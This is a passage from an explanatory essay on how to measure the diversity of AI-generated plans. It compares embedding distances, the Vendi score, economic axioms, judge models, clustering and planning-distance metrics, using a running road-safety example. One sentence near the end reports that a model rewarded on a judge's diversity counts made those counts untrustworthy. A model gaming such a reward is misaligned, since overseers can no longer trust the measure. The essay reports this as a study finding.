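Adding a copy of A lowers both the mean distance and the Vendi score, as it should. Adding a copy of D raises both because it makes the mix of approaches more even, although it gives the council nothing new. Mean distance ranks the copy of D above the campaign, while the Vendi score correctly ranks the campaign higher.

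In a more extreme example, Mironov and Prokhorenkova place 16 points in a square with sides of length 1. With four points stacked on each corner, the mean distance is 0.91, the highest possible, while a set that also covers the middle scores only 0.71. Picking plans to maximise mean distance could likewise produce several copies of a few extreme proposals.

Whether evenness should count depends on what the score is for. It matters for studying what a model tends to write, because a model that proposes cameras 19 times in 20 differs from one that proposes them half the time. It also matters if the council will read only two plans, chosen at random. If the council reads all of them, copies waste some time but don't reduce the number of options.

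If the model that proposes cameras 19 times in 20 proposes closing the city centre to cars in the other plan, the Vendi score of the 20 plans is only 1.22, even though they contain two approaches. Pasarkar and Dieng found the same weakness in tests, where the standard score was about 3 for a collection with four kinds of item, one of them rare. They therefore added a setting called the order, written *q*, which controls how much rare items count. The standard score has order 1. At order 0.1, the 20 plans score 1.85, and at infinite order, where only the most common kind matters, they score 1.05. Pasarkar and Dieng recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity and infinite order for detecting duplicates. A low order seems better for a plan set, because the unusual plan is often the one worth finding.

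### Similarities that never reach zero

The examples so far have assumed that plans with different approaches have a similarity of 0. Embeddings rarely give a value that low, and the baseline similarity in the reanalysis by Schaeffer and colleagues was around 0.7. If A, B and C still have a similarity of 1 to each other but every other pair has 0.7, the mean distance falls from 0.70 to 0.21 and the Vendi score from 2.59 to 1.74, even though the five plans are unchanged.

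The Vendi score is an effective number of items that have a similarity of 0 to each other, and no two plans for the same city are that different. At this baseline, even five plans with five different approaches would score only 2.42, so a score of 1.74 does not mean that the set contains fewer than two ideas.

This makes published scores hard to interpret. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran several text generation methods 15 times per request, for tasks such as scientific ideas and argumentative essays. The average Vendi scores were between about 1.5 and 3.5. We can't infer from these scores how many different ideas each set of 15 answers contained. Even 15 different ideas would score only 3.8 if every pair had a similarity of 0.7, and the similarity between different ideas may be quite far from 0.7 for these requests and this embedding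 model. The scores are better evidence of which method produced more variety, because the requests and embedding model were the same throughout.

Correcting each similarity for the baseline can help, since it turns 0.7 into 0 and brings the road-deaths set's score back to 2.59. Real similarities vary around the baseline, though, so some corrected values will be negative. Some eigenvalues may then be negative too, and the Vendi formula is undefined for those. It is simpler to score a reference set with the same number of plans that people agree are all different, and report both scores.

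### What a diversity score should do

Instead of testing formulas on one example after another, ecologists, economists and mathematicians have tried to write down conditions that any good diversity score should meet. Pasarkar and Dieng list five, which they credit to Leinster and Cobbold:

- Effective number: N equally common, wholly different kinds score N, and identical items score 1.
- Identical kinds: merging two identical kinds into one leaves the score unchanged.
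- Monotonicity: if items become more similar, the score falls.
- Partitioning: if a collection splits into groups with nothing in common, its score depends only on the groups' sizes and scores.
- Symmetry: the order of the items doesn't matter.

A score can meet the condition about identical kinds and still change when someone adds a copy of a plan, because merging A and B produces one plan with twice the weight.

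Economists have tended to ask for more. The best-known formula is from Martin Weitzman's *On Diversity* (1992), which was influential in decisions about which species to save. As Dowden (2011), in *An axiomatic approach to diversity*, explains it, the score of a set is the score without one of its members plus that member's distance from its nearest neighbour in the rest, for whichever member gives the highest total:

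V(S) = max over i of [V(S without i) + distance from i to the nearest other member]

A single plan scores 0. In the road-deaths set, starting from one camera plan, the junction and ambulance plans each add 1, for a total of 2. B and C add nothing, and neither would any further copy, while the information campaign would add 0.5. For a council that reads every plan, this score is rather more suitable than mean distance or the Vendi score. One flaw in the formula, shown by an example from Dowden, is that two sets can score the same even though one has a larger distance between two of its members and is otherwise equal.

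Other economists started from freedom of choice. In 1990, Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proposed three conditions for ranking sets of options by how much freedom they offer. First, any two sets with one option each are equal, since neither offers a choice. Second, two options offer more freedom than one. Third, adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more. They proved that the only ranking that meets all three conditions is by number of options, even though each condition sounds harmless.

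That is an odd result for plans. A set with only the cameras and a set with only the junctions are equal because neither offers any freedom. If the AI system adds the "smart enforcement corridors" to both, then under the third condition they are still equal. But the junctions set now offers a choice between junctions and cameras, while the cameras set offers the same cameras twice. Anyone who thinks copies add no freedom must reject one of the three conditions. The third is the obvious one to reject, because what an option adds depends on what is already in the set.

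Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe (2002) proposed valuing a set by its attributes. Each attribute has a weight, and a set's score is the total weight of the attributes that at least one member has. Copies add nothing, and the user can give more weight to who pays than to who supplies the cameras. This score can rank sets differently from one based on distances. In an example from Dowden, one organism has five features, a second shares four of them and has one new one, and a third has only one of the original five. The first and third look less alike than the first and second, but they have only five features between them, while the first and second have six. Counting features makes sense if a council wants to collect useful measures from several plans, but distances are probably a better guide if it will adopt one plan whole.

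Dowden also found a less obvious conflict, proving that four conditions on a diversity score cannot all hold. The first three are that copies add nothing, that larger distances mean more diversity, and that tiny changes in distance make only tiny changes to the score. The fourth, evenness, seems natural too. It requires that, for a fixed total distance between a new plan and the existing ones, the set is more diverse if the new plan is equally far from all of them than if it is close to some and far from others.

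The proof works by adding copies. Take two plans, P and Q, that are 1 apart. A new plan X is 2 away from P and 1 away from Q, while another new plan Y is 1.01 away from both. X should make the set more diverse, because it is much farther from P and only a hair closer to Q. Now add copies of Q until there are 99 of them. X's total distance from all the plans is 2 + 99 = 101, and Y's is 100 × 1.01 = 101. The totals are equal and Y's distances are even, so the evenness condition favours Y. But copies add nothing, so X should still win. (If 1.01 doesn't seem close enough to 1, more copies allow a smaller gap.)

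Mironov and Prokhorenkova checked 14 existing measures against three conditions. The score should rise whenever any distance rises, adding a new item should give a higher score than adding a copy, and small changes in distance should not make the score jump. None of the 14 met all three. Mean distance fails the condition about copies, as the campaign example showed. The smallest distance fails because it ignores every pair except the closest. Mironov and Prokhorenkova also found a case in which moving one point away from both others lowers the standard Vendi score slightly, from 1.941 to 1.916, although Pasarkar and Dieng write that Vendi scores satisfy the conditions from ecology. The Vendi score's failure over copies is probably more serious for plan sets. The second and third conditions together imply that the score can't depend on which plan is copied, but it was 2.38 with a copy of A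 and 2.75 with a copy of D.

Mironov and Prokhorenkova showed that the three conditions are compatible by constructing two measures that meet them all. For each group size from two up to the whole set, one of the measures finds the group whose pairwise distances have the largest product, then adds up those products. Any group that contains both a plan and its copy has a product of 0. The road-deaths set scores 2, adding a copy of any plan leaves the score at 2, and adding the information campaign raises it to 2.125. Computing time grows so fast with the size of the set that the measure is impractical for large collections, but it is practical for five plans. The result isn't an effective number, and Mironov and Prokhorenkova did not try the measure on real data.

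### Agreement with human judges

A formula can break a condition and still agree with people most of the time. The most relevant evidence is from *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026), in which groups of language-model agents discussed a research topic and then wrote a proposal. The study collected more than 10,000 proposals on 20 topics and varied the agents' roles, group size and who could talk to whom. Leaderless groups of agents playing early-career researchers produced the most varied proposals, with a Vendi score of 8.08. Groups of agents playing experts from different fields produced the least varied (4.65), though a judge model rated their proposals somewhat higher for quality (8.50 against 7.88 out of 10).

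To check the scores, Chen and colleagues asked five PhD students in AI to say which of two sets of proposals contained more diverse research ideas. Each student made 100 comparisons without knowing how the agents had worked together. The Vendi score agreed with the majority of the students in 87% of cases and the mean cosine distance in 81%, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

This seems to conflict with the concordance test by Lee and colleagues, in which standard measures often failed to tell two approaches from three. But the students probably had an easier task, because they compared sets from different kinds of group, and some kinds had nearly twice the Vendi score of others. If four in five comparisons were clear, a score could match people's judgments on 95% of the clear ones and only 55% of the close ones and still reach 87% agreement overall. Chen and colleagues do not report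 agreement separately for close comparisons, so we don't know whether this happened.

Their own results suggest that small differences between scores are unreliable. Groups that mixed senior and junior researchers had a higher Vendi score than groups without roles (6.08 against 5.57) but a lower mean distance (0.272 against 0.285). With a different embedding model, the Vendi scores were almost equal, at 4.13 and 4.14.

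The proposals were also easier to compare than most plans would be, because they all consisted of a title, background, a hypothesis and a method. In principle, the Vendi score should be better than mean distance at distinguishing a set with three approaches from one with four, because it doesn't level off in the same way as a set becomes more varied. But any score will be unreliable if the similarities used to calculate it are inaccurate.

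Chen and colleagues found little variety in policy proposals and considered this appropriate, arguing that facts or consensus constrain the answers. That assumption is doubtful for a city's road-safety plans, where a low score could equally mean that the model left out reasonable options.

### Counting only usable plans

None of these scores takes quality into account, so a planner could raise them by padding the set with unusable plans. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, propose a measure called effective semantic diversity, which gives credit only for outputs that pass a quality threshold:

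effective semantic diversity = different usable outputs ÷ all outputs

If all five plans for reducing road deaths are usable, the set has three different approaches and scores 3/5, or 0.6. If the city learns that most victims die before any ambulance could reach them, plan E no longer counts and the score falls to 0.4.

Shypula and colleagues tested the idea on computer programs, because a computer can check both quality and sameness. They wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks and had each model write 32 programs per task. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned a result for every test input, and two programs counted as the same if all their results matched.

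Including quality reversed some of the findings. Models tuned on human preferences were less diverse than models without that tuning when measured by the distance between embeddings, but more diverse when measured by effective semantic diversity. The tuned models repeated themselves more among their valid programs, but they wrote so many more valid programs that they still produced more distinct programs.

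Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, separated these two effects in the Olmo 3 family of models. Tuning removes wrong answers, which are often varied, and it can also narrow the range of right ones. When they looked only at correct answers, 83% of the diversity loss remained on a test of following instructions, compared with 38% on a set of short programming problems. Whether a fall in diversity is mostly a loss of correct alternatives or mostly a loss of errors can therefore depend on the task.

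Shypula and colleagues also define a version that averages over pairs, because the simple version depends on the number of outputs. Oddly, it counts a pair as different if only one of the two outputs is valid, so the road-deaths set would score 0.7 whether or not the ambulance plan was usable. For creative writing, where there is no test to run, they use a formula without this problem. A judge model rates the quality of each text and the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1. To get the distance between two texts, they multiply the two quality ratings together, then multiply the result by 1 minus the similarity. With a quality of 0 for the ambulance plan and 1 for the rest, the road-deaths set scores 0.3.

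Plans are closer to creative writing than to programs, since someone has to judge whether each one is usable. A strict judge might reject congestion pricing because drivers would object, and the score would then favour sets of familiar proposals. It is safer to report the score with and without the rejected plans, and to give the council a list of those plans with the reasons they were rejected.

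## Sorting plans into distinct approaches

A council can find out how many approaches it has without measuring distances between plans. Someone decides whether the two plans in each pair are the same in the respect that matters, groups the matching plans and counts the groups. In the road-deaths set, the groups are enforcement (A, B and C), junctions (D) and ambulances (E). The council can check and dispute each of these decisions, which is hard to do with a cosine similarity of 0.75.

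The count makes sense only if no plan belongs to two groups. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) points out that texts divide into separate groups exactly when sameness is an equivalence relation. This means that every text is the same as itself; if A is the same as B, then B is the same as A; and if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C (transitivity). *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), an overview of such methods, treats sameness as meeting these conditions, but real judgments about plans may not.

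### Two-way entailment

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, used entailment to tell when a language model is unsure of a fact. A model that answers "Paris" and then "It's Paris" has given one answer, while a model that answers "Paris" and then "Rome" has given two. Their method works like this:

1. Sample several answers to a question, and let the first answer start a group.
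2. Compare each further answer with the first member of every existing group. A small language model trained on entailment decides whether the old answer entails the new one, and then whether the new one entails the old one. The question is part of the input, because "Paris" alone entails nothing.
3. If the entailment holds in both directions, add the answer to the group. If no group matches, start a new one.
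4. Calculate the entropy of the groups, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of group i.

The result is called semantic entropy. The original version uses the language model's probabilities, but Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) found in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that each group's share of the answers works about as well. For the road-deaths set, the entropy is 0.95, the natural logarithm of its Vendi score of 2.59.

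Kuhn and colleagues checked the entailment decisions by hand and found them right about 93% of the time for trivia answers and 95% for answers about a given passage. When they raised the temperature until many answers were nonsense, accuracy fell to 61%.

Plans are much longer than trivia answers, and two-way entailment is probably too strict for them. If one camera plan proposes 40 cameras and another proposes 50, neither entails the other, so they count as two plans. A detailed plan and its summary also count as two, because the summary doesn't entail the details, even if the plan entails the summary. Farquhar and colleagues had this problem even with short answers, when their method separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" as the launch date of a television service. They also tried a looser rule, under which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the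 other. That rule would group the detailed plan with its summary, but it would still separate the 40-camera plan from the 50-camera plan.

Entailment can also fail to separate answers that differ. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had language models write 11 programs for each of 1,711 programming problems. On more than 80% of the Python and database problems, an entailment model put all 11 programs in one group, because it could not reliably tell apart programs that did different things. Good results on trivia are therefore weak evidence that an entailment model can sort plans.

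### A classifier trained on human labels

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) replaces entailment with a more practical test, functional equivalence. Two answers are different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot and different character names are therefore equivalent. By this test, a council that has seen the camera plan would gain nothing from the smart corridor plan, but it might gain something from the patrol plan, depending on what it still has to decide.

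The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers to open-ended requests and used 1,000 of them to train a classifier. To sort a new answer, they compare it with a random member of each existing group and put it in the first group that matches. Their diversity score, distinct_k, is the number of groups among k answers.

On the 100 pairs left for testing, the classifier's accuracy was 79% according to the main text and 71% according to an appendix. With only 100 pairs, either figure could easily be off by eight points.

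Errors of this size can substantially change a count, making repetitive sets look more varied and varied sets look more repetitive. Suppose a more accurate classifier is wrong about one pair in ten, and its errors are independent. It then has a 61% chance (1 − 0.9⁹) of splitting ten copies of one plan into more than one group, and it sorts ten wholly different plans into about seven groups on average.

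The counts can still reveal large differences. Using the same classifier, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* that ten answers from a model fell into an average of 8.13 groups before tuning and 2.58 after. The untuned model's answers also scored far lower for quality, so some of the extra groups probably contained answers that nobody would want.

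Zhang and colleagues found that ten answers from models such as GPT-4o, which are now old, fell into fewer than three groups. When they kept the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one each time, three models roughly matched the variety of eight human writers. All eight writers were on the research team, so a broader group would probably have given more varied answers.

A classifier learns what counts as "the same" from its training examples, which here include jokes, stories and shopping advice. To sort plans, someone would have to label pairs of plans and train a classifier on them. This approach can work in a narrow field. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes a classifier for solutions to mathematics problems that was right on 89% of 200 test examples.

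### A judge model with a written definition

A judge model needs a definition of sameness but no training examples. Bouchard and colleagues asked one whether two programs would produce the same output for every valid input, then ran the programs to check. In at least 93% of the judge's groups with more than one program, every program gave the same result. For database queries, "the same result" meant only that they all passed or all failed. The judge also separated 10% to 18% of the Python programs from others that gave identical outputs.

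Nobody can run a plan for a city in this way. The closest precedent is the judge that Lee and colleagues built for mathematics and checked against the human labels they had used to test distances. The judge used the same three criteria as the annotators, under which two solutions take different approaches if they differ meaningfully in mathematical tools, setup or viewpoint.

Finding only one approach in a set of plans means little if the problem allows only one, so Lee and colleagues first looked for problems that allow several. They removed problems that a small model nearly always failed or could solve in a few lines. GPT-5.2 proposed four approaches to each remaining problem, the small model tried each approach eight times, and the researchers kept the approaches that produced at least one correct answer. GPT-5.2 then judged whether these were distinct. About a third of the problems in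 the main collection had at least three distinct approaches, compared with under 1% in a collection of easy word problems and nearly half in a collection of olympiad problems.

GPT-5.2 also sorted the solutions. Given a problem and up to eight correct solutions, it divided them into groups and gave each group a name and a short explanation of its core idea. For longer lists, it sorted batches of eight, then sorted one representative from each resulting group.

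In early trials, the judge separated solutions too readily, for instance because of notation or an extra checking step. Lee and colleagues therefore listed differences to ignore and told the judge to merge groups when in doubt. Two solutions usually belong together if one sentence can explain why both work, which is a good test for plans too. For example, "Drivers slow down because they expect a penalty" explains why plans A, B and C work, but not why D does.

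### How good was the judge?

The judge matched the human labels on 85% of the 80 test pairs, while the two annotators of each pair agreed with each other on 80%. These figures measure different things, so they don't show that the judge is better than a person. The annotators agreed on 64 pairs. On each of the other 16, one answered "same" and the other "different", so one of them matched the label the researchers finally chose. The average annotator therefore matched the final label on 64 + 8 = 72 pairs, or 90%. This figure somewhat favors the annotators, since their own answers determined most of the labels, but it is closer to a measure of what the judge had to do.

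The judge made only two mistakes on the 64 clear pairs. It matched 68 of all 80 pairs (85%), so it matched only six of the 16 disputed ones, which is no better than guessing. A council could probably trust such a judge to classify cameras and ambulances as different approaches, but not to decide whether cameras and patrols are different approaches.

Lee and colleagues repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 5, a judge from another company. It also matched 85% of the labels, but only 57 of the 64 for clear pairs, so it must have matched 11 for disputed pairs. The two judges therefore disagreed on at least ten of the 80 pairs, despite having the same overall score.

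### Expected coverage

The number of groups depends on how many plans someone collects. To compare models fairly, Lee and colleagues use expected coverage, written cov@N, which is the number of different approaches one would expect to find in N usable plans from a model. If someone has sorted M plans into groups of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on, the estimate is:

cov@N = Σ [1 − C(M − nᵢ, N) ÷ C(M, N)]

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is 0 if b is larger than a. The fraction is the chance that a random selection of N plans misses group i, so each term is the chance that the selection includes at least one plan from that group.

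Suppose a council member reads two of the five road-deaths plans, chosen at random. There are C(5, 2) = 10 possible pairs. Only one (D and E) contains no enforcement plan, so the chance of seeing enforcement is 0.9. Six pairs leave out the junctions plan and six leave out the ambulance plan, so the chance of seeing each is 0.4. Expected coverage is 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.7 approaches. It rises to 2.2 for three plans and to 3 for all five.

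This measure is easier to interpret than the Vendi score, and a larger N gives rare approaches more weight. For the earlier example of 19 camera plans and one plan to close the city centre to cars, cov@5 is 1.25 and cov@20 is 2. The measure doesn't count approaches that appear in none of the M plans. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) shows that small samples tend to miss some of the kinds of answer a model can give.

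The result also depends on the judge. Lee and colleagues calculated cov@16 for a small model before and after several kinds of further training. Coverage was highest before the training with both judges (2.30 with GPT-5.2 and 2.13 with Claude Sonnet 5). But the trained version with the highest coverage according to GPT-5.2 (1.88) had the lowest according to Claude (1.71). A difference of 0.1 or 0.2 in coverage therefore means little unless it appears with several judges.

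### When sameness is not transitive

Suppose the AI system adds plan F, which installs cameras and rebuilds the worst junctions. A judge might reasonably call F the same as A, because both use cameras, and the same as D, because both rebuild junctions. But A and D are different, so these judgments of sameness are not transitive.

If a program compares each plan with the first member of each group, the number of groups depends on the order of the plans. If it takes A, then D, then F, it makes two groups, with F joining A. If it starts with F, it makes one group, since A and D both match F. Comparing with a random member, as Zhang and colleagues do, can give different counts even when the order stays the same.

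Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their groups may depend on the order in which answers are compared, but found that most cases were clear enough for this not to matter. That is plausible for short factual answers, such as the capital of France, but less so for plans, which often combine several measures. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested which of two answers a judge model preferred, and found that GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were least consistent when the models being compared were about equally good. Judgments of whether two plans are the same may likewise be least consistent for borderline pairs.

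One remedy is to merge all plans connected by a chain of matches, as *HEDGE* (2025) does for answers about images. The order of the plans then makes no difference, but A and D end up in the same group because F connects them. Another remedy is to put each new plan in the group it matches best instead of the first one it matches. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) does this, but it still compares each answer with only one representative per group and states that it assumes transitivity.

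With five plans, it is better to judge all ten pairs and check the judgments for contradictions. A judge that sorts the whole list at once, like Lee and colleagues', avoids contradictions in its output only because it has to put each plan in one group.

When plans combine several measures, it may make more sense to sort the measures than the plans. Farquhar and colleagues did something similar with biographies, breaking them into single factual claims before comparing meanings. F would then count as two measures already in the set, and the council would learn that F is a new combination but contains no new approach.

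### How finely to divide

A definition also has a grain, meaning how small a difference is enough to separate two plans. Depending on the grain, the road-deaths set contains anything from one approach to four:

| Plans are the same if they share | Groups | Count |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | A and B; C; D; E | 4 |
| A central mechanism | A, B and C; D; E | 3 |
| A stage (before or after the crash) | A, B, C and D; E | 2 |
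| A goal | all five | 1 |

None of these counts is wrong. Patrols and cameras count as two approaches if the council is choosing what to buy, and as one if it is deciding whether to rely on penalties at all. But "four distinct approaches" sounds better than two, so whoever presents the plans has a reason to prefer the finer definition.

Small changes in the wording of a judge's instructions can change how finely it sorts plans. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* has its judge decide whether the second answer would give the reader substantially new information. A second camera plan with different funding might well do so, even though its approach is the same.

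How finely to sort the plans also depends on how the groups will be used. If the council only wants a count, wrongly splitting a group is the more serious error, because it exaggerates how much choice there is. This favours Lee and colleagues' rule of merging when in doubt. If the system shows the council just one plan from each group, wrongly merging two plans is worse, because the council won't see a real alternative. The rule should then be to split when in doubt, even if the council sees a few duplicates.

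When it is unclear how finely to group the plans, an evaluator can report two counts. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* uses several variants of a model to judge each pair of answers and produces both a finer and a coarser grouping, depending on how confident the variants are that two answers match. A range such as "between two and four approaches" is less satisfying than a single number, but it may be more accurate.

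### What the judge and the planner both miss

A judge model trained on much the same text as the planner may make the same mistakes. If that text lists "smart corridors" as a separate innovation from speed cameras, the judge may treat them as separate too. It may also merge plans that differ in ways the text rarely discusses, such as whether the police or a private firm keeps the camera footage.

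Using a judge from another company is a sensible precaution, but the companies' training data overlap. Agreement between the judges therefore shows only that the result doesn't depend on one company's model, not that it is right. The 80 human-labelled pairs are better evidence because the annotators decided without seeing a model's answer. However, GPT-5.2 proposed the approaches that determined which problems qualified, so the study excluded any problem whose alternatives the model failed to generate.

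A judge can also become less reliable when its counts are used as a reward. When Lee and colleagues rewarded a model for scoring well on a judge's counts, those counts stopped being trustworthy.

### Writing a definition for plans

Lee and colleagues expect other fields to need their own definitions. For a policy or business plan, the most important part is probably the mechanism, stated as who or what has to change, what makes it change, and why that would achieve the goal. Speed cameras slow drivers through the threat of a fine, and slower cars kill fewer people. Rebuilt junctions change where road users meet, which doesn't depend on the threat of a fine.

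The definition then has to settle several cases that don't arise in mathematics:

- Combined plans: does the judge sort them by their main measure, or sort each measure separately?
- Scale: is a trial with three cameras the same plan as a network of 300?
- Responsibility and cost: do two plans differ if the same measure has a different operator or someone else pays for it?
- Timing: is doing the same thing five years later an alternative?

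The definition also needs a list of differences to ignore, such as names, headings, length and the order of the steps. Whether scale and timing belong on that list may depend on the decision. A company that is losing customers might treat a price cut and a loyalty discount as one approach if it is choosing between lower prices and better service, but as two if it has already decided to lower prices. The definition could also separate plans by frame, but someone would first have to find out whether people agree about frames.

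Before the definition is used, two or more people who know the subject should independently apply it to the same pairs of plans. If they often disagree, the definition needs more work, and a judge model can't be expected to make up for its flaws. Lee and colleagues developed their instructions on one set of labelled pairs and tested them on another, which matters because anyone can adjust a prompt until it fits the pairs it was developed on. The test pairs should include plenty of hard cases, like cameras and patrols, because a judge that gets those wrong can still score well on a set of easy ones.

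Lee and colleagues paid about $7 in computing costs to sort up to 64 solutions to each of 150 problems. A council could therefore afford to run two judges, shuffle the order of the plans a few times, and have a person read every pair on which the results differ.

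## Comparing what plans do and how they turn out

Sorting plans by approach requires judging what each plan means. Automated planning programs can often avoid this judgment because their plans are formal lists of actions. Each action has preconditions, facts that must be true before it can happen, and effects, facts it makes true or false. A plan is valid if carrying out its actions in order leads from the starting situation to the goal. A program can check whether a plan is valid and compare what two plans do, regardless of how people describe them.

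### Actions, causal links and states

Srivastava, Nguyen and colleagues (2007) proposed three distances between plans that work for any planning problem, and Nguyen and colleagues developed them further. The simplest uses the bigram formula with actions in place of bigrams:

action-set distance = 1 − (actions in both plans ÷ actions in either plan)

Written formally, the speed camera plan (A) might have three actions: choose the sites, install the cameras and post the fines. Suppose a second version adds a road-safety newsletter that nobody reads. The two versions share three of four actions, so their distance is 0.25, although the mechanism is the same.

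A causal link records that one action creates a condition required by a later action or by the goal. Plan A has three links: the choice of sites allows the installation, the cameras supply evidence for the fines, and the fines slow drivers down. The formula is the same as before, with links in place of actions. A newsletter unconnected to the other actions or the goal has no links, so the distance falls to 0. If the newsletter lists the camera sites, however, it depends on the first action, which adds a fourth link and returns the distance to 0.25.

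The third distance compares states, meaning the facts that are true after each step. The program compares the two plans' states step by step and averages the results. If one plan is shorter, the program can assume that it stays in its final state. Adding a pointless newsletter to the end of plan A then creates no distance from the original plan. Adding it at the beginning delays every later state by one step, which creates a distance of 0.46 if the only facts recorded are that the sites are chosen, the cameras are up and the fines are in the post.

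The three distances can differ sharply for the same pair of plans. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, two plans share no actions, so their action-set distance is 1. Their state distance is only 0.5 because they pass through similar situations on the way to the goal.

### Padding and renaming

Padding is common in practice. Roberts, Howe and Ray (2014), in *Evaluating Diversity In Classical Planning*, tested a planner that steers its search away from plans it has already found. It produced 1,848 plans for a group of problems about moving crates with trucks and hoists, but only 54 were unique. Two plans count as the same if one contains all of the other's actions, so padded and reordered copies, such as the newsletter version of plan A, are not counted as new plans.

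The uniqueness test misses some padding. If one version of A has a newsletter and another has a launch party, neither contains the other, so both count as unique unless the plain version is also in the set. Roberts and colleagues therefore added a parsimony ratio. They look for the shortest valid plan that uses only the original plan's actions, then divide its length by the original's. The newsletter version has a ratio of 3/4. A random search on the crate problems produced 3,181 unique plans, but their average ratio was 0.74, so roughly a quarter of the actions in an average plan were unnecessary.

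The same paper introduces overlap, the number of plans that two planners have in common. On the crate problems, the random search and the diversity-seeking planner had no plans in common. Overlap could show whether a second AI system contributes anything new, but it counts only exact matches, and two systems would hardly ever write the same plan word for word.

These measures suit problems in which a plan either reaches the goal or doesn't, because extra actions are then wasted. But a city can always reduce deaths further, so extra actions may still be useful. Plan F, which installs cameras and also rebuilds the worst junctions, would count as a padded copy of plan A because it contains all of plan A's actions.

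Comparing action sets also exaggerates the difference between plans when only a name changes. Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning*, compared two crate plans that were identical except that one used truck 0 and the other truck 1. Nine of the 15 actions in each plan mention the truck, so the plans shared only six of 24 distinct actions, and their action-set distance was 0.75. They propose comparing when and in what order plans reach the parts of the goal, and the two crate plans were identical on that measure. A council would probably also consider two camera plans the same if they differed only in supplier.

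*Landmark-Based Plan Distance Measures for Diverse Planning* (Bryce, 2014) deals with both padding and renaming. A landmark is a condition that every valid plan must satisfy at some point. Some landmarks list alternatives, and a plan needs at least one of them. In Bryce's example, a traveller has to pass through one of four places to reach the destination. To compare two plans, a program takes each landmark that lists alternatives and divides the number of alternatives that only one plan uses by the number that either plan uses. The landmark distance is the average of these fractions. If two travellers both go through the first place, but one takes a pointless detour and comes back before going on, the landmark distance between their plans is 0, while the action-set distance is 0.5.

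For the road-deaths set, a landmark might be that drivers slow down, road users come into conflict less often, or the injured get treatment sooner. The distance is then 0 between cameras and patrols and 1 between cameras and junctions, and newsletters make no difference. In a formal problem, a program can work out landmarks from the actions' preconditions and effects. For a city, somebody would have to write them, which is much the same work as defining the approaches. Bryce also points out that plans can't vary on a landmark the program missed.

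Goldman and Kuter (2015), in *Measuring Plan Diversity*, objected that the earlier distances had no theoretical basis and could give inconsistent results on the same plans. They proposed measuring how surprising one plan is to someone who already knows the other. No algorithm can compute this exactly, so they approximate it with an ordinary file compressor:

compression distance = [C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)] ÷ the larger of C(x) and C(y)

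C(x) is the compressed size of plan x, and C(xy) is the compressed size of both plans together. If two plans compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 600 bytes together, their distance is (600 − 400) ÷ 500, or 0.4. The method needs only the text of the plans, but Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues (2024) point out in *Behaviour Planning* that it handles differences in naming and format poorly. For plans in prose, it would be little better than counting shared phrases.

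### Choosing the differences in advance

Myers and Lee built differences into the plans instead of looking for them afterwards. Their planner has a description of the domain that ranks the options by qualities users care about. For example, among types of accommodation, a campsite ranks highest for affordability and a hotel for comfort. To produce five itineraries, the program divides each quality's range into five intervals and randomly gives each itinerary one interval per quality. One itinerary might be assigned the cheapest fifth for affordability and the middle fifth for comfort. The planner then gives priority to choices that fit those intervals. For sets of two to six itineraries, this method covered the range of costs, travel times and distances better than random choices did.

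Behaviour spaces, from the 2024 paper by Abdelwahed and colleagues, use a similar idea to evaluate plans as well as generate them. The user chooses a few features and lists the possible values of each. Each combination of values is called a behaviour, and a set's score is the number of different behaviours among its plans. For robot rovers collecting samples, the features might be the number of rovers and the order of the samples. In one example with two sets of three plans, the first set has a higher average action-set distance (0.81 against 0.55) but covers only two behaviours, while the second covers three.

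The program finds a plan, rules out that plan's whole cell, and then searches for a plan in another cell. Abdelwahed and colleagues compared this method with choosing five plans that maximise the total action-set distance. On the 131 problems that both methods solved when only the shortest plans were allowed, ruling out cells produced an average of 4.3 behaviours per problem, against 2.5 for maximising distance. The comparison favours the new method, which was designed to raise this score. The new planner also solved far fewer problems, and Abdelwahed and colleagues attribute this mainly to how it encodes them.

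A behaviour space for the road-deaths set might have two features: the mechanism (enforcement, road layout or medical care) and whether the plan needs extra staff every year. A and B share a cell, while C, D and E each have their own, so the set covers four of the six cells. One empty cell is medical care without extra staff, which might prompt someone to think of automatic crash alerts. The space has no cell for reducing car trips, because nobody listed that as a mechanism.

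### Can a plan in prose supply the inputs?

Most of these methods need information that a plan written in ordinary language doesn't contain.

| Comparison | Needs, besides the plans | Difficulty with prose |
|---|---|---|
| Action sets, uniqueness | Nothing | It is unclear what counts as one action |
| Parsimony | A way to test whether a shorter plan works | Nobody can test this for a city |
| Causal links | Each action's preconditions and effects | Plans seldom state them all |
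| States | A simulator | Any simulator of a city is rough |
| Landmarks | Conditions that every valid plan must meet | Someone must write them |
| Compression | A file compressor | Rewording changes the result |
| Built-in differences | Options ranked by quality | Someone must write the rankings |
| Behaviour space | Features and their values | Someone must choose them and classify each plan |

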